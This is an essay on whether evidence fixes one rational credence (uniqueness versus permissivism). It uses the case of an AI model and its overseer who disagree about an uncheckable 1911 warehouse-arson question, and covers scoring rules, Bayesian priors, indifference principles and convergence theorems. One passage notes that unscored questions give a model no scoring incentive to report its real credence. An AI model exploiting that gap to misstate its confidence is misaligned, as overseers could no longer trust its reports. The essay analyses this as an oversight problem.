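# Does evidence fix one rational credence? Uniqueness, permissivism and the grading of AI credences

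## Grading a credence when the answer cannot be checked

In epistemology, uniqueness is the thesis that any body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a claim rational. Permissivism denies this and holds that some bodies of evidence make more than one attitude rational. Philosophers have debated the two since the mid-2000s, mostly with jurors, scientists and religious believers in mind. The debate also matters to people who train and test AI models, because models now attach degrees of confidence to their answers, and those need to be graded. Graders usually wait until the truth is known and compare the model's confidence with it. When the truth never becomes known, they have little to go on except the evidence, so they need to know how far it narrows the range of rational degrees of confidence.

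Suppose a warehouse burned down in 1911, and a historian asks an AI model whether the owner set the fire. The surviving file contains an insurance policy that the owner had increased two months before the fire, an inspector's report that mentions faulty wiring, and two conflicting witness statements. No more evidence will ever turn up. The model reads the file and puts the probability that the owner did it at 0.6. The overseer (the person, institution or model that grades another model's answers) reads the same file and would have put it at 0.4. Has either of them made a mistake?

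Suppose two people read the same file and reach different credences. According to uniqueness, roughly, at least one of them must have made a mistake. A permissivist could reply that the file is thin and contradictory, and that both credences are sensible.

The numbers 0.6 and 0.4 are credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, written as numbers from 0 to 1. *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023) gives the example of Sonia, who is 80% sure that it is raining in Singapore, a credence of 0.8. If it is raining, her credence is more accurate than 0.7 would have been and less accurate than 0.9, but it makes little sense to call it true or false.

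The warehouse question is uncheckable, meaning that it has an answer but no available overseer can find it out. A question can be uncheckable even when no records have been lost. Schoenfield uses the example of whether it will rain in Honolulu exactly a hundred years from now, which nobody who has to grade a credence this week can check.

A model and an overseer who share a file may still differ in their total evidence, which is everything a person or model has to go on that bears on the claim. The model may have absorbed a good deal about insurance fraud in the 1910s from its training text, and the overseer may know nothing about it. If so, 0.6 and 0.4 could each be the right response to different evidence. Real models and overseers probably differ in this way most of the time. Uniqueness and permissivism disagree only about cases where the total evidence is the same, so I will assume from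 here on that the model and the overseer have the same background knowledge as well as the same file.

### Scoring a credence against the truth

When the answers become known, there are good ways to grade credences. The most familiar standard is calibration, the agreement between stated credences and how often the claims turn out true. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that a well-calibrated model that is 70% confident on a set of questions should be right on about 70% of them.

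Calibration is a property of a set of credences, so it is of limited use for grading any single one. The model might have put 0.6 on the warehouse claim and on nine other claims, and six of the ten might be true. The overseer might have put 0.4 on the warehouse claim and on a different nine, and four of those ten might be true. Both would be perfectly calibrated on their own ten claims and yet disagree about the warehouse.

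Calibration is also easy to achieve with little information. If sixty of a hundred claims are true, someone who knows only that total can assign 0.6 to every claim and be perfectly calibrated. Someone better informed might assign 0.9 to fifty of the claims, of which forty-five are true, and 0.3 to the other fifty, of which fifteen are true. Those credences are also calibrated, but they are far more useful because they show which claims to trust.

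The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects this difference. It is the squared distance between a credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. The person who always says 0.6 averages 0.24 over the hundred claims, and the better-informed person averages 0.15. In the warehouse case, if the owner did set the fire, the model's penalty would be (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the overseer's would be (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the owner did not, the two penalties would be swapped.

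The Brier score has another property that matters more here: it gives a reporter a reason to be honest. Let p be the chance that the claim is true and q the credence that someone reports. With probability p the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is false and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out leaves p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

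(p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the claim is. It does not contain q, so the reporter cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is the expected penalty added by reporting q instead of p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the total expected penalty is lowest when the reporter gives p.

Some plausible penalties do not work this way. If the grader used the distance between credence and outcome without squaring it, the expected penalty would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For any p above one half, this falls as q rises, all the way to q = 1. The table shows the squared and unsquared penalties for a claim with a chance of 0.6.

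| Reported credence | Expected penalty, squared distance | Expected penalty, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. The plain distance is not proper, because a reporter who is 60% sure gets the best expected score by claiming certainty.

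So far p has been the chance of the claim, but a reporter deciding what to say has only a credence and doesn't know the chance. The algebra is the same if p stands for the credence. Horowitz and colleagues define strict propriety in terms of credences. Their definition requires that when the reporter calculates expected scores using any probability function (an assignment of credences that obeys the laws of probability), that same function has the best expected score.

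In the warehouse case, the model's credence of 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24 for its own report and 0.28 for the overseer's. The overseer's credence of 0.4 swaps those figures, so each party's calculation puts its own report ahead by 0.04. The scoring rule gives both a reason to report honestly, but until the outcome is known it gives no reason to prefer either number.

### When no outcome arrives

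If a question is scored only with probability r, and whether it is scored doesn't depend on the answer, the expected penalty for reporting q instead of p shrinks to r(p − q)². If the grader learns the answer to one such question in a hundred, a model with a credence of 0.6 that reports 0.4 faces an expected penalty of only 0.0004. On a question like the warehouse, r is zero and every report has the same expected penalty. The scoring rule then gives the model no reason to prefer an honest report, so even a slight pressure from elsewhere, such as an overseer's mild preference for confident answers, can determine what it reports.

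(Developers can of course train a model with proper scoring rules on questions that do have answers, and hope that the habit carries over to the rest. Whether it does is an empirical matter.)

An overseer who cannot check the answer still has the file, so the natural approach is evidence-based grading, which rewards a credence for fitting the evidence instead of for matching the truth. This approach has merit even when the answer can be checked, because evidence can mislead, which makes a single outcome a poor measure of a single credence. If the owner was innocent, a credence of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.36 even if the reasoning behind it was faultless, while a wild guess of 0.1 receives a penalty of only 0.01. A grader who looks at the evidence can give credit for the careful reasoning.

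When answers can be checked, the grader's opinions don't affect the grade, and luck averages out over many questions. When credences are graded against the evidence instead, the grader must decide what the evidence supports. An overseer who thinks the file supports 0.4 will see a credence of 0.6 as an error of 0.2, but it is an error only if some fact about what the file supports rules out 0.6.

### What developers ask of their models

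Developers already hold their models to standards of this general kind. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), a long statement of the values it intends for its Claude models, which it uses in training. As part of honesty, Anthropic wants Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it actually has.

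That short passage contains several demands. Conveying the confidence one really has is a matter of sincerity, and a model that holds 0.6 and writes 0.6 has met that demand, whatever the file supports. Calibration in the strict sense can be measured only against outcomes. Only the phrase about evidence and sound reasoning applies to the 0.6 on the warehouse claim, and it leaves open whether they lead to a single number. Because of the remark about official bodies, a grader who follows this text cannot simply treat the official view as the right credence.

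OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Express uncertainty" among the principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a revision that reorganised the guidance around five values. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old. One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On that paraphrase, the value is mostly about candour, and a grader who had some way of reading off the model's real credence could enforce it without any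 view about what the evidence supports. A grader applying Anthropic's phrase would need such a view, and so would have to face the philosophers' dispute.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

In the survey *Permissivism*, Smith (2023) traces the current form of the debate to Roger White's 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness". White took the name "Uniqueness" from Richard Feldman's then-forthcoming paper "Reasonable Religious Disagreements". In Smith's paraphrase, both philosophers use the name for the claim that a given body of evidence supports a single rational attitude. In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Jackson and LaFore define uniqueness a little more cautiously, as the thesis that there is at most one rational attitude, which leaves open that some evidence might make none rational. The difference rarely matters, and "exactly one" is simpler to work with. By 2023, Horowitz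 and colleagues had counted more than eighty papers on the subject since White's.

Uniqueness and permissivism each have a quick intuitive case. Horowitz and Dogramaci, who defend uniqueness, point out that to wonder what to think about a claim is just to wonder how likely it is given the evidence, and that this question seems to presuppose one answer. Their example is a weather forecaster who announces both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers this afternoon. On the permissivist side, Smith asks whether there is really one rational credence that a flock of crows is within a kilometre of here, or that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. It seems hard to believe that the principles of rationality are fine-grained enough to determine a number.

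Uniqueness is a universal claim about every body of evidence and every proposition, so one exception refutes it. Permissivism is the existential claim that there are exceptions, and it leaves open how many there are and where they occur. A permissivist can therefore agree that only one credence is rational for a fair coin's landing tails, and permissivists can disagree about which cases are permissive.

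Neither thesis alone settles the warehouse case. If uniqueness is true, the model and the overseer cannot both be right, but the error may be the model's, the overseer's or both, since the file might support 0.5 or 0.2 instead. If permissivism is true, perhaps neither has made a mistake, but anyone defending the model's 0.6 still has to argue that this file permits more than one credence and that 0.6 is one of them.

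Two kinds of range are easy to confuse in this debate. A permitted range from 0.4 to 0.7 is a set of rival credences, each a single number that someone could rationally hold on the same evidence. An interval credence of [0.4, 0.7] is a single reasoner's attitude when no one number represents their confidence well. A defender of uniqueness must reject the permitted range but can accept the interval as the one rational response to unclear evidence.

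### Three choices within each thesis

Smith identifies three questions that divide the versions of both theses, and the answers change what an overseer could conclude about 0.6 and 0.4.

Uniqueness can be a thesis about belief or about credence. Feldman and White first wrote about the traditional attitudes of belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment, though Smith reports that most defenders of uniqueness also accept the stricter version for credences. If credences are precise, the stricter version implies that 0.60 and 0.61 cannot both be rational on the same evidence. Jackson and LaFore note that a philosopher might accept permissivism about credences and deny it about beliefs. In the warehouse case, the model, at 0.6, and the overseer, at 0.4, might both suspend judgment on whether the owner did it, even though their credences differ. An overseer who grades credences therefore needs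 to know whether uniqueness holds for credences, and showing that it holds for beliefs would not settle that.

Interpersonal permissivism allows different people with the same evidence to hold different rational attitudes. Usually the idea is that each person brings a different but respectable approach to the evidence, and that the approach and the evidence together fix one attitude for that person. Intrapersonal permissivism allows a single person more than one rational attitude on the same evidence. Horowitz and Dogramaci's forecaster is much less of a problem for the interpersonal view, since 40% and 60% would come from two forecasters rather than one. Jackson and LaFore also distinguish views that permit different attitudes at one moment from views that permit them only at different moments. If the same model gave 0.6 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, with the same evidence and the same approach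 to it, interpersonal permissivism would not permit the change. The change would be rational only on an intrapersonal view that allows switching over time.

The remaining question is whether someone in a permissive case can rationally recognise it as one, for example whether the overseer can rationally hold 0.4 while believing that 0.6 is also a rational response to the same file. Acknowledged permissivism is the view that this is possible. Unacknowledged permissivism is the view that permissive cases exist but the people in them cannot rationally see them that way. Smith, who has defended a view of this kind, stresses that in its moderate form, somebody with different evidence can still identify a permissive case. The participants cannot, because on this view regarding a rival attitude as equally rational puts pressure on a person to change their own.

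This makes grading awkward when the overseer has read the same file as the model and settled on a credence of 0.4. If moderate unacknowledged permissivism is right, 0.4 and the model's 0.6 may both be rational, but the overseer cannot rationally keep 0.4 while also marking 0.6 as rational. An outsider with different evidence could mark both as rational.

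## How different priors turn the same evidence into different credences

The model and the overseer could have reached 0.6 and 0.4 on the warehouse fire without either making a mistake, because they may have started from different priors. A prior is the set of credences, including conditional ones, that a reasoner brings to the evidence. Bayesians have an exact account of how priors and evidence combine, so we can see how much of a disagreement comes from the priors.

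In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham (2013) counts a view as Bayesian if it includes two norms. The first, coherence, requires credences to obey the laws of probability. The second, conditionalization, requires someone who learns E and nothing else to set their new credence in any claim A to their old credence in A given E.

Write P(A) for a credence in A, and P(A | E) for a credence in A given E. By the laws of probability,

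P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

The same formula holds with not-A in place of A. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

P(A | E) / P(not-A | E) = [P(A) / P(not-A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not-A)]

The odds of a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a credence of 0.1 to odds of 1/9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

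If an agnostic starts with a credence of 0.5 and a sceptic with 0.1, they can agree that the evidence is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false and still reach different credences. The agnostic's odds rise from 1:1 to 6:1, a credence of about 0.86. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a credence of 0.40. Their different priors leave them on opposite sides of 0.5.

The warehouse credences could have come about in the same way. Before opening the file, the model might have thought that owners set one in five such fires, and the overseer one in ten. If the file is six times more likely when the owner set the fire than when the owner didn't, it would raise the model's credence from 0.2 to 0.6 and the overseer's from 0.1 to 0.4.

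Now suppose that more evidence arrives, in independent pieces that are each six times likelier if the claim is true.

| Pieces of evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Agnostic's odds and credence | Sceptic's odds and credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (0.50) | 1/9 (0.10) |
| 1 | 6 | 6 (0.86) | 2/3 (0.40) |
| 2 | 36 | 36 (0.97) | 4 (0.80) |
| 3 | 216 | 216 (0.995) | 24 (0.96) |

The agnostic's odds stay nine times the sceptic's in every row because each new piece of evidence multiplies both by the same number. A credence of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19, so the agnostic needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach it, and the sceptic needs 171.

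Unlike the ratio of the odds, the gap between the two credences changes as evidence comes in. It starts at 0.40, widens to 0.46 after the first piece, and then shrinks to less than 0.04. Enough evidence will bring the two credences close together, but a small amount may leave them further apart than they were at the start.

### When the readers also disagree about the evidence

So far both readers have used the same likelihood ratio, which is reasonable when the hypothesis is sharply stated. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two scientists disagree significantly about how likely a hypothesis makes some important evidence, once all the background assumptions are explicit, they must understand the hypothesis quite differently.

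But "the owner didn't do it" is a broad hypothesis. It covers faulty wiring, a careless tenant and a rival with a grudge, in both growing and failing businesses. How likely the evidence is under that hypothesis depends on how a reader spreads credence over those possibilities.

Suppose both readers think there is a 0.6 chance that an owner who planned arson would have increased the insurance beforehand. They also agree that an innocent owner would have done so with a chance of 0.3 if the business was growing and 0.05 if it wasn't. One reader thinks that 20% of innocent owners had growing businesses, so the overall chance that an innocent owner would have increased the insurance is 0.10 and the likelihood ratio is 6. The other thinks that 80% did, which makes the chance 0.25 and the likelihood ratio 2.4. If both started with a credence of 0.2 in the owner's guilt, learning that the owner increased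 the insurance raises the first reader's credence to 0.6 and the second's to 0.375. They disagree about guilt, despite starting with the same credence in it, because they had different priors about how many innocent owners had growing businesses.

The same evidence can even move two people's credences in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that shared evidence drives two Bayesians further apart in this way exactly when the more doubtful one has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the other has one above 1. In one of their examples, two people agree that a coin is fair but have credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in an unrelated claim G. Both have a credence of 0.5 in the "matching" claim that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. When they see the coin land heads, the matching claim becomes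 equivalent to G, so their credences in it move to 0.1 and 0.9 without either person violating any Bayesian norm.

### Whether a Bayesian can accept uniqueness

If a reasoner's credences always come from conditionalization, their prior and total evidence together determine those credences. Two such reasoners with the same total evidence can therefore have different credences only if their priors differ. As Meacham points out, uniqueness then amounts to the claim that only one prior is permissible.

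Meacham breaks this claim into two parts: each reasoner has only one permissible prior, and the permissible priors are the same for everybody. A permissivist can reject either part. Someone who rejects only the second thinks that each person has exactly one permissible prior, but that it varies from person to person. Someone who rejects only the first thinks that each person has several permissible priors, and that they are the same for everybody. No Bayesian of any kind lets a reasoner who already has credences choose among several responses to new evidence.

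So a Bayesian can consistently accept uniqueness, and Meacham cites Roger White and David Christensen as two who do. But the two Bayesian norms don't specify which prior is right. Titelbaum (2024) calls this the Problem of the Priors and says people usually cite it as the most important objection to Bayesian epistemology. Meacham illustrates the problem with a reasoner who has just come into existence and knows nothing. It is hard to see how rationality could require this reasoner to have one particular credence that several thousand chickens are nearby.

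Subjective Bayesians conclude that no such requirement exists. As Lopez-Wild describes their position in *Testing for Priors*, your beliefs need only be coherent to be rational. De Canson tries to show what is attractive about the view but admits that the objections to it seem conclusive.

One of those objections comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue". In the encyclopedia's version, an object is grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2030, or if it is blue and the time is 2030 or later. Every emerald examined so far has been green. "All emeralds are always green" and "all emeralds are always grue" both entail those observations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the observations don't change their relative odds. Someone whose prior favoured grue would still expect emeralds to be blue in 2030, however many green ones they had seen, and extreme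 subjectivists have to call this person rational.

Most people would want to rule that prior out, but ruling out some priors doesn't single one out. According to Meacham, the most widely supported constraint links credences to known chances. If all you know about a claim is that it has a 50% chance of coming true, your credence in it should be 0.5. This constraint is enough to refute extreme subjectivism, since some coherent priors violate it. But it still allows a broad range of priors, and it doesn't help when the objective chance is unknown, as with the chance that a warehouse owner in 1911 was an arsonist. Meacham thinks the usual additions don't narrow the range to one prior either, unless they include a strong principle of indifference.

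### Attempts to fix one prior

The principle of indifference gives equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. If you know only that a prize is behind one of three doors, your credence that it is behind the first should be 1/3. If the principle gave such a clear answer in every case, it would supply the single prior that uniqueness needs.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised the best-known case against the principle of indifference. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and you know nothing else about the factory. How confident should you be that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less?

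If you are indifferent over side lengths up to 2 cm, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. If you are indifferent over face areas, which go up to 4 cm², it is 1/4, because a side of 1 cm gives an area of 1 cm². Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, sets out the same puzzle with volumes, which go up to 8 cm³ and give 1/8. You were equally ignorant of length, area and volume, and all three descriptions pick out the same cubes.

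Meacham argues that the difficulty is general and that a defender of indifference has only bad options. Requiring indifference over every quantity leads to contradictions, as it does here. Allowing people to choose which quantity to be indifferent over hardly constrains their credences. Requiring indifference over one special quantity, such as length, means explaining why that quantity leads to the right credences, and Meacham sees no good explanation.

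White replied in a 2010 paper, which Meacham discusses at length, that the cube factory shows only that people misjudge when their evidence is balanced. Suppose your evidence were balanced between a length of 0 to 1 cm and a length of 1 to 2 cm, and also balanced among areas of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 cm². A length of 0 to 1 cm is the same possibility as an area of 0 to 1 cm², and a length of 1 to 2 cm is the same possibility as an area of 1 to 4 cm². You would then have no more reason to believe that the area is between 1 and 4 cm² than to believe that it is between 1 and 2 cm². That is absurd, because the first claim is true whenever the second is, and in other cases too. So at least one of the judgments of balance must be wrong, and the principle can survive.

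Meacham objects that the absurdity depends on what it takes to have no more reason for one claim than for another, which White never explains. I would add that even if White is right, the reply shows that you misjudged the balance somewhere but doesn't give you a credence for the cube.

Indifference can also make learning impossible. Suppose you are about to watch a thousand tosses of a coin that may be bent, and you treat every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely. Half of the sequences that begin with nine heads continue with a tenth, and half of the sequences that share any other beginning also continue with heads, so your credence in heads on the next toss will always be 0.5. If you instead treat every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, which is also a form of indifference, nine heads in a row will raise your credence in heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 10/11.

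Maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes championed, extends indifference to cases where you know a little. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes, and it is highest when the probabilities are equal. The rule is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know. If you know nothing about a die, you get 1/6 for each face. If you know that its long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probabilities rise with each face, from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six.

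Maximum entropy is an attractive way to use partial information, but it requires a list of possible outcomes first. For a continuous quantity, the standard entropy formula favours an even spread over whichever variable is used to state the problem. The cube factory answer is therefore 1/2 again if the problem is stated in lengths, but 1/4 if it is stated in areas. For this reason, Meacham lists maximum entropy among the strong indifference principles.

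Simplicity priors give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, rather than treating all hypotheses equally. In the version that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, a hypothesis gets a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, so each extra bit halves the weight. This seems to deal with grue, since "grue" takes longer to define in English than "green" does.

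However, length depends on the language. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2030 and green afterwards) would need a date to define "green". Similarly, according to the encyclopedia's note, if priors depended on the grammatical form of a hypothesis, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" would get the same prior because they have the same form.

There is a limit to how much the choice of programming language can matter. Suppose a translator from language V into language U takes up c bits. Any hypothesis that takes L bits in V takes at most L + c bits in U, since you can write it in V and attach the translator. Its weight in U is therefore at least 2^(−c) times its weight in V. A translator from U into V gives a similar bound in the other direction, so the two weights differ by at most a constant factor that is the same for every hypothesis.

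A constant factor may not matter much with unlimited evidence, but when there is little evidence, it can matter more than all of it. Even a ten-bit translator, which would be very short, allows a factor of 1,024, while the likelihood ratio in the warehouse example was 6.

Van Fraassen regards it as settled that neither indifference nor any other logical principle assigns probabilities uniquely. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that the more basic mistake is trying to represent complete ignorance with probabilities at all. A completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in "the side is at most 1 cm" as in the narrower claim "the side is at most 0.5 cm", and Norton holds that no probability distribution can represent this. Defenders of uniqueness therefore can't yet point to a procedure for finding a uniquely rational prior, though these arguments don't prove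 that no such prior exists.

### Whether evidence makes the prior irrelevant

Many Bayesians have thought that the choice of prior matters less than it seems to, because enough shared evidence will "wash out" the differences. A simple case shows why. Two people want to predict whether a process will succeed on its next trial, and they think that it has some fixed but unknown rate of success. Each of them has a Beta prior, a standard way of spreading credence over the possible rates. A Beta(a, b) prior works roughly as if its holder had already seen a successes and b failures. After k successes in n real trials, the credence that the next trial will succeed is

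(a + k) / (a + b + n)

One person has a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. The other has a Beta(1, 9) prior, which strongly favours low rates. Before any trials, their predictions are 0.5 and 0.1, like those of the agnostic and the sceptic.

| Results | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 9) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
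| 70 successes in 100 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.051 |
| 700 successes in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.006 |

The priors still make a big difference to the credences after ten trials but almost none after a thousand, because adding eight imaginary failures to a thousand real trials barely changes them.

Mathematicians have proved much more general results. The best known are by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) and by Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. Gaifman and Snir consider reasoners who have credences in all the sentences of a rich formal language and who learn whether one test sentence after another is true. Gaifman and Snir make two main assumptions. The tests must separate the possible worlds, which means that any two worlds differ on at least one test. The reasoners must also be equally dogmatic, which means, roughly, that they give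 zero credence to the same sentences.

From these assumptions they prove that, with probability 1, each reasoner's credence goes to 1 in every true sentence and to 0 in every false one. They also prove that the largest gap between the two reasoners' credences, across all sentences, goes to 0. This second result applies even to questions about the future whose answers keep changing, such as whether the next toss will land heads.

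Blackwell and Dubins reached a similar conclusion without relying on the formal language. As Nielsen and Stewart state the theorem, two reasoners share a growing stream of evidence that eventually settles every question they have credences in. If the first reasoner gives zero probability to everything that the second gives zero probability to, the first must have a credence of 1 that their opinions will merge.

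These assumptions are stronger than they look. The person who treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely is certain that heads will come up half the time in the long run. Someone with a Beta(1, 1) prior gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly one half, because that prior spreads probability evenly over infinitely many possible frequencies. The two are therefore not equally dogmatic, and the theorems don't apply to them. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the person with the Beta(1, 1) prior has a credence of 0.700 that the next toss will land heads, while the other person's credence is still 0.5 and will stay there however many more tosses they see.

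Nielsen and Stewart also work out what happens when the assumption about zeros holds only in part. Any prior is a weighted mixture of a part that satisfies the assumption relative to the other reasoner's prior and a part that completely violates it. If the first part has a weight of 0.7, a reasoner with that prior must have a credence of 0.7 that the two reasoners will eventually agree, and of 0.3 that they will end up as far apart as possible. Nielsen and Stewart see no good reason to treat the assumption as a requirement of rationality.

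The phrase "with probability 1" refers to probability under the reasoner's own prior, so the theorems establish that Bayesians must be certain of converging, but not that they will. Gaifman and Snir say that their results give an "inner justification" and don't justify any particular prior. Belot (2013) describes a reasoner who sees the digits of a binary sequence one at a time and tries to work out whether they encode a rational number. For any Bayesian in this position, infinitely many sequences would prevent them from ever converging to the truth.

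For anyone who needs an answer by a certain date, the lack of a deadline is probably the bigger problem. Gaifman and Snir note that, without further assumptions, nobody can estimate how long the long run is. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. When each independent piece of evidence is six times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, the sceptic who starts at 0.1 needs three pieces to pass 0.95. Someone who starts at one in a million needs ten, and at one in a trillion, eighteen. However much evidence there is, someone with a low enough prior above zero will need more.

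Even reasoners with moderate-looking priors can take a long time to reach similar credences. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two reasoners with priors of Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) who watch the same coin. It measures the largest gap between their credences in any claim about the coin's future, including its long-run frequency of heads. In 80 simulated runs, with each coin's bias drawn at random from the first reasoner's prior, this gap was below 0.30 in only 14% of runs after 500 flips and in 68% after 2,000. Predictions about the next flip converge much faster. In one run with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the two predictions differed by about 0.01 after 600 flips, while the largest gap was still 0.23.

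### Hypotheses that no observation can separate

The assumption about separating tests matters most for uncheckable questions. If two hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible observation, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so no amount of evidence changes a reader's prior odds between the two. John Earman used results about empirically indistinguishable hypotheses to argue for a version of scientific anti-realism. Douven and Horsten (1998) criticise that argument in *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability*, but the point about likelihood ratios holds whether or not Earman's argument succeeds.

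More evidence can even widen such a disagreement. Suppose one reader gives the two hypotheses credences of 0.3 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1 and 0.3, and both give 0.6 to everything else. If evidence then rules out everything else, the first reader's credences become 0.75 and 0.25, and the second's become 0.25 and 0.75. Their disagreement about the first hypothesis has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, and no observation will reduce it.

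The warehouse question differs slightly because some imaginable observations would separate the hypotheses. A signed confession from the owner, for example, would probably bring the model's and the overseer's credences together. But no more evidence will turn up, so their credences won't converge here either. If they reached 0.6 and 0.4 from priors of 0.2 and 0.1, they will stay there.

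## Whether evidence alone can leave a choice

Priors of 0.2 and 0.1 explain how the model and the overseer could have reached different credences about the warehouse fire, but they don't show that both credences are rational. Roger White has a short argument that the same evidence can't point both ways. (It is separate from White's argument about a pill that produces beliefs at random.) Demircioğlu (2021), in *In Defense of Conditional Uniqueness*, quotes the 2014 version, which has three premises:

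1. It is rational for someone to believe a claim if and only if their total evidence supports it.
2. If a body of evidence supports a claim, it necessarily does so.
3. No body of evidence supports both a claim and its denial.

Suppose a juror rationally believes that the defendant is guilty. By premise 1, the juror's evidence supports guilt. By premise 2, it would support guilt whoever had it, and by premise 3, it can't also support innocence. So, by premise 1 again, nobody with the same evidence could rationally believe that the defendant is innocent.

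The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than uniqueness. It rules out opposite beliefs on the same evidence, but one juror could still believe the defendant is guilty while another suspends judgment. It also does little to constrain credences. If the warehouse file can't favour both guilt and innocence, perhaps 0.6 and 0.4 can't both be rational, but 0.6 and 0.9 still could be. To get uniqueness for credences, White would need the premise that no evidence supports two different numbers, which is more or less what permissivists deny.

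Permissivists also question what "supports" means. The philosopher Thomas Kelly points out that White treats support as a relation between two things, the evidence and the claim. Subjective Bayesians add a third, the reasoner's prior. Other permissivists replace the prior with an interpretation of the evidence, a preferred language, or a set of epistemic standards, such as a way of trading off simplicity against explanatory power.

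The agnostic and the sceptic, who started with credences of 0.5 and 0.1, illustrate Kelly's point. Evidence that is six times as likely if the claim is true raises both their credences, so in one sense it supports the claim for everybody. But it takes the agnostic to 0.86 and the sceptic only to 0.40. Premise 1 is about what it is rational to believe, so "supports" has to mean "makes probable", and whether the evidence makes the claim probable depends on the prior. Adding "relative to the reasoner's prior" to each premise weakens the conclusion to the claim that two people with the same evidence and the same prior can't rationally hold opposite beliefs. A subjective Bayesian can accept that. White could insist that only one prior is rational, but would then need a separate argument for it.

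### If only the evidence matters

Evidentialism is the view that a person's evidence alone determines which attitudes are justified for them. Richard Feldman, who defended it with Earl Conee in 1985, later argued that "a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward any particular proposition." Evidentialism seems to support this second view, because if only evidence matters, it is hard to see what could make different attitudes rational for two people with the same evidence.

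Jackson argues in *Permissivist Evidentialism* that evidentialism doesn't imply uniqueness. Evidentialism says that R(E), the set of attitudes that are rational on evidence E, depends only on E, so everyone with the same evidence has the same options. Uniqueness says that R(E) has exactly one member. For the warehouse file, R(E) might contain only 0.4, or every credence from 0.4 to 0.7. Both are compatible with evidentialism, as long as R(E) is the same for the model and the overseer.

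Most permissivists reject evidentialism, because they think that evidence and standards together determine what is rational. On their view, 0.6 might be rational for the model but irrational for the overseer, whose standards lead to 0.4. If Jackson is right, the evidence permits the overseer to have any credence it permits the model to have, and no further epistemic fact favors one permitted credence over another.

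Demircioğlu defends conditional uniqueness, the thesis that if evidence alone determines rationality, then uniqueness is true. This would rule out Jackson's position. Demircioğlu agrees that the thesis is not trivially true and supports it with a repaired version of White's argument. The repaired premise 3 is that even if some evidence could support both a claim and its denial, such evidence would defeat itself and no longer make either belief rational.

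Demircioğlu defends premise 2 at greater length. If you could learn what your evidence supports only from experience, you would need more evidence to find out, then still more to find out what that evidence supports, and so on without end. Since people do sometimes know what their evidence supports, they must be able to work it out by reflection. Demircioğlu concludes that facts about support are necessary, because you can't discover by reflection alone what merely happens to be true.

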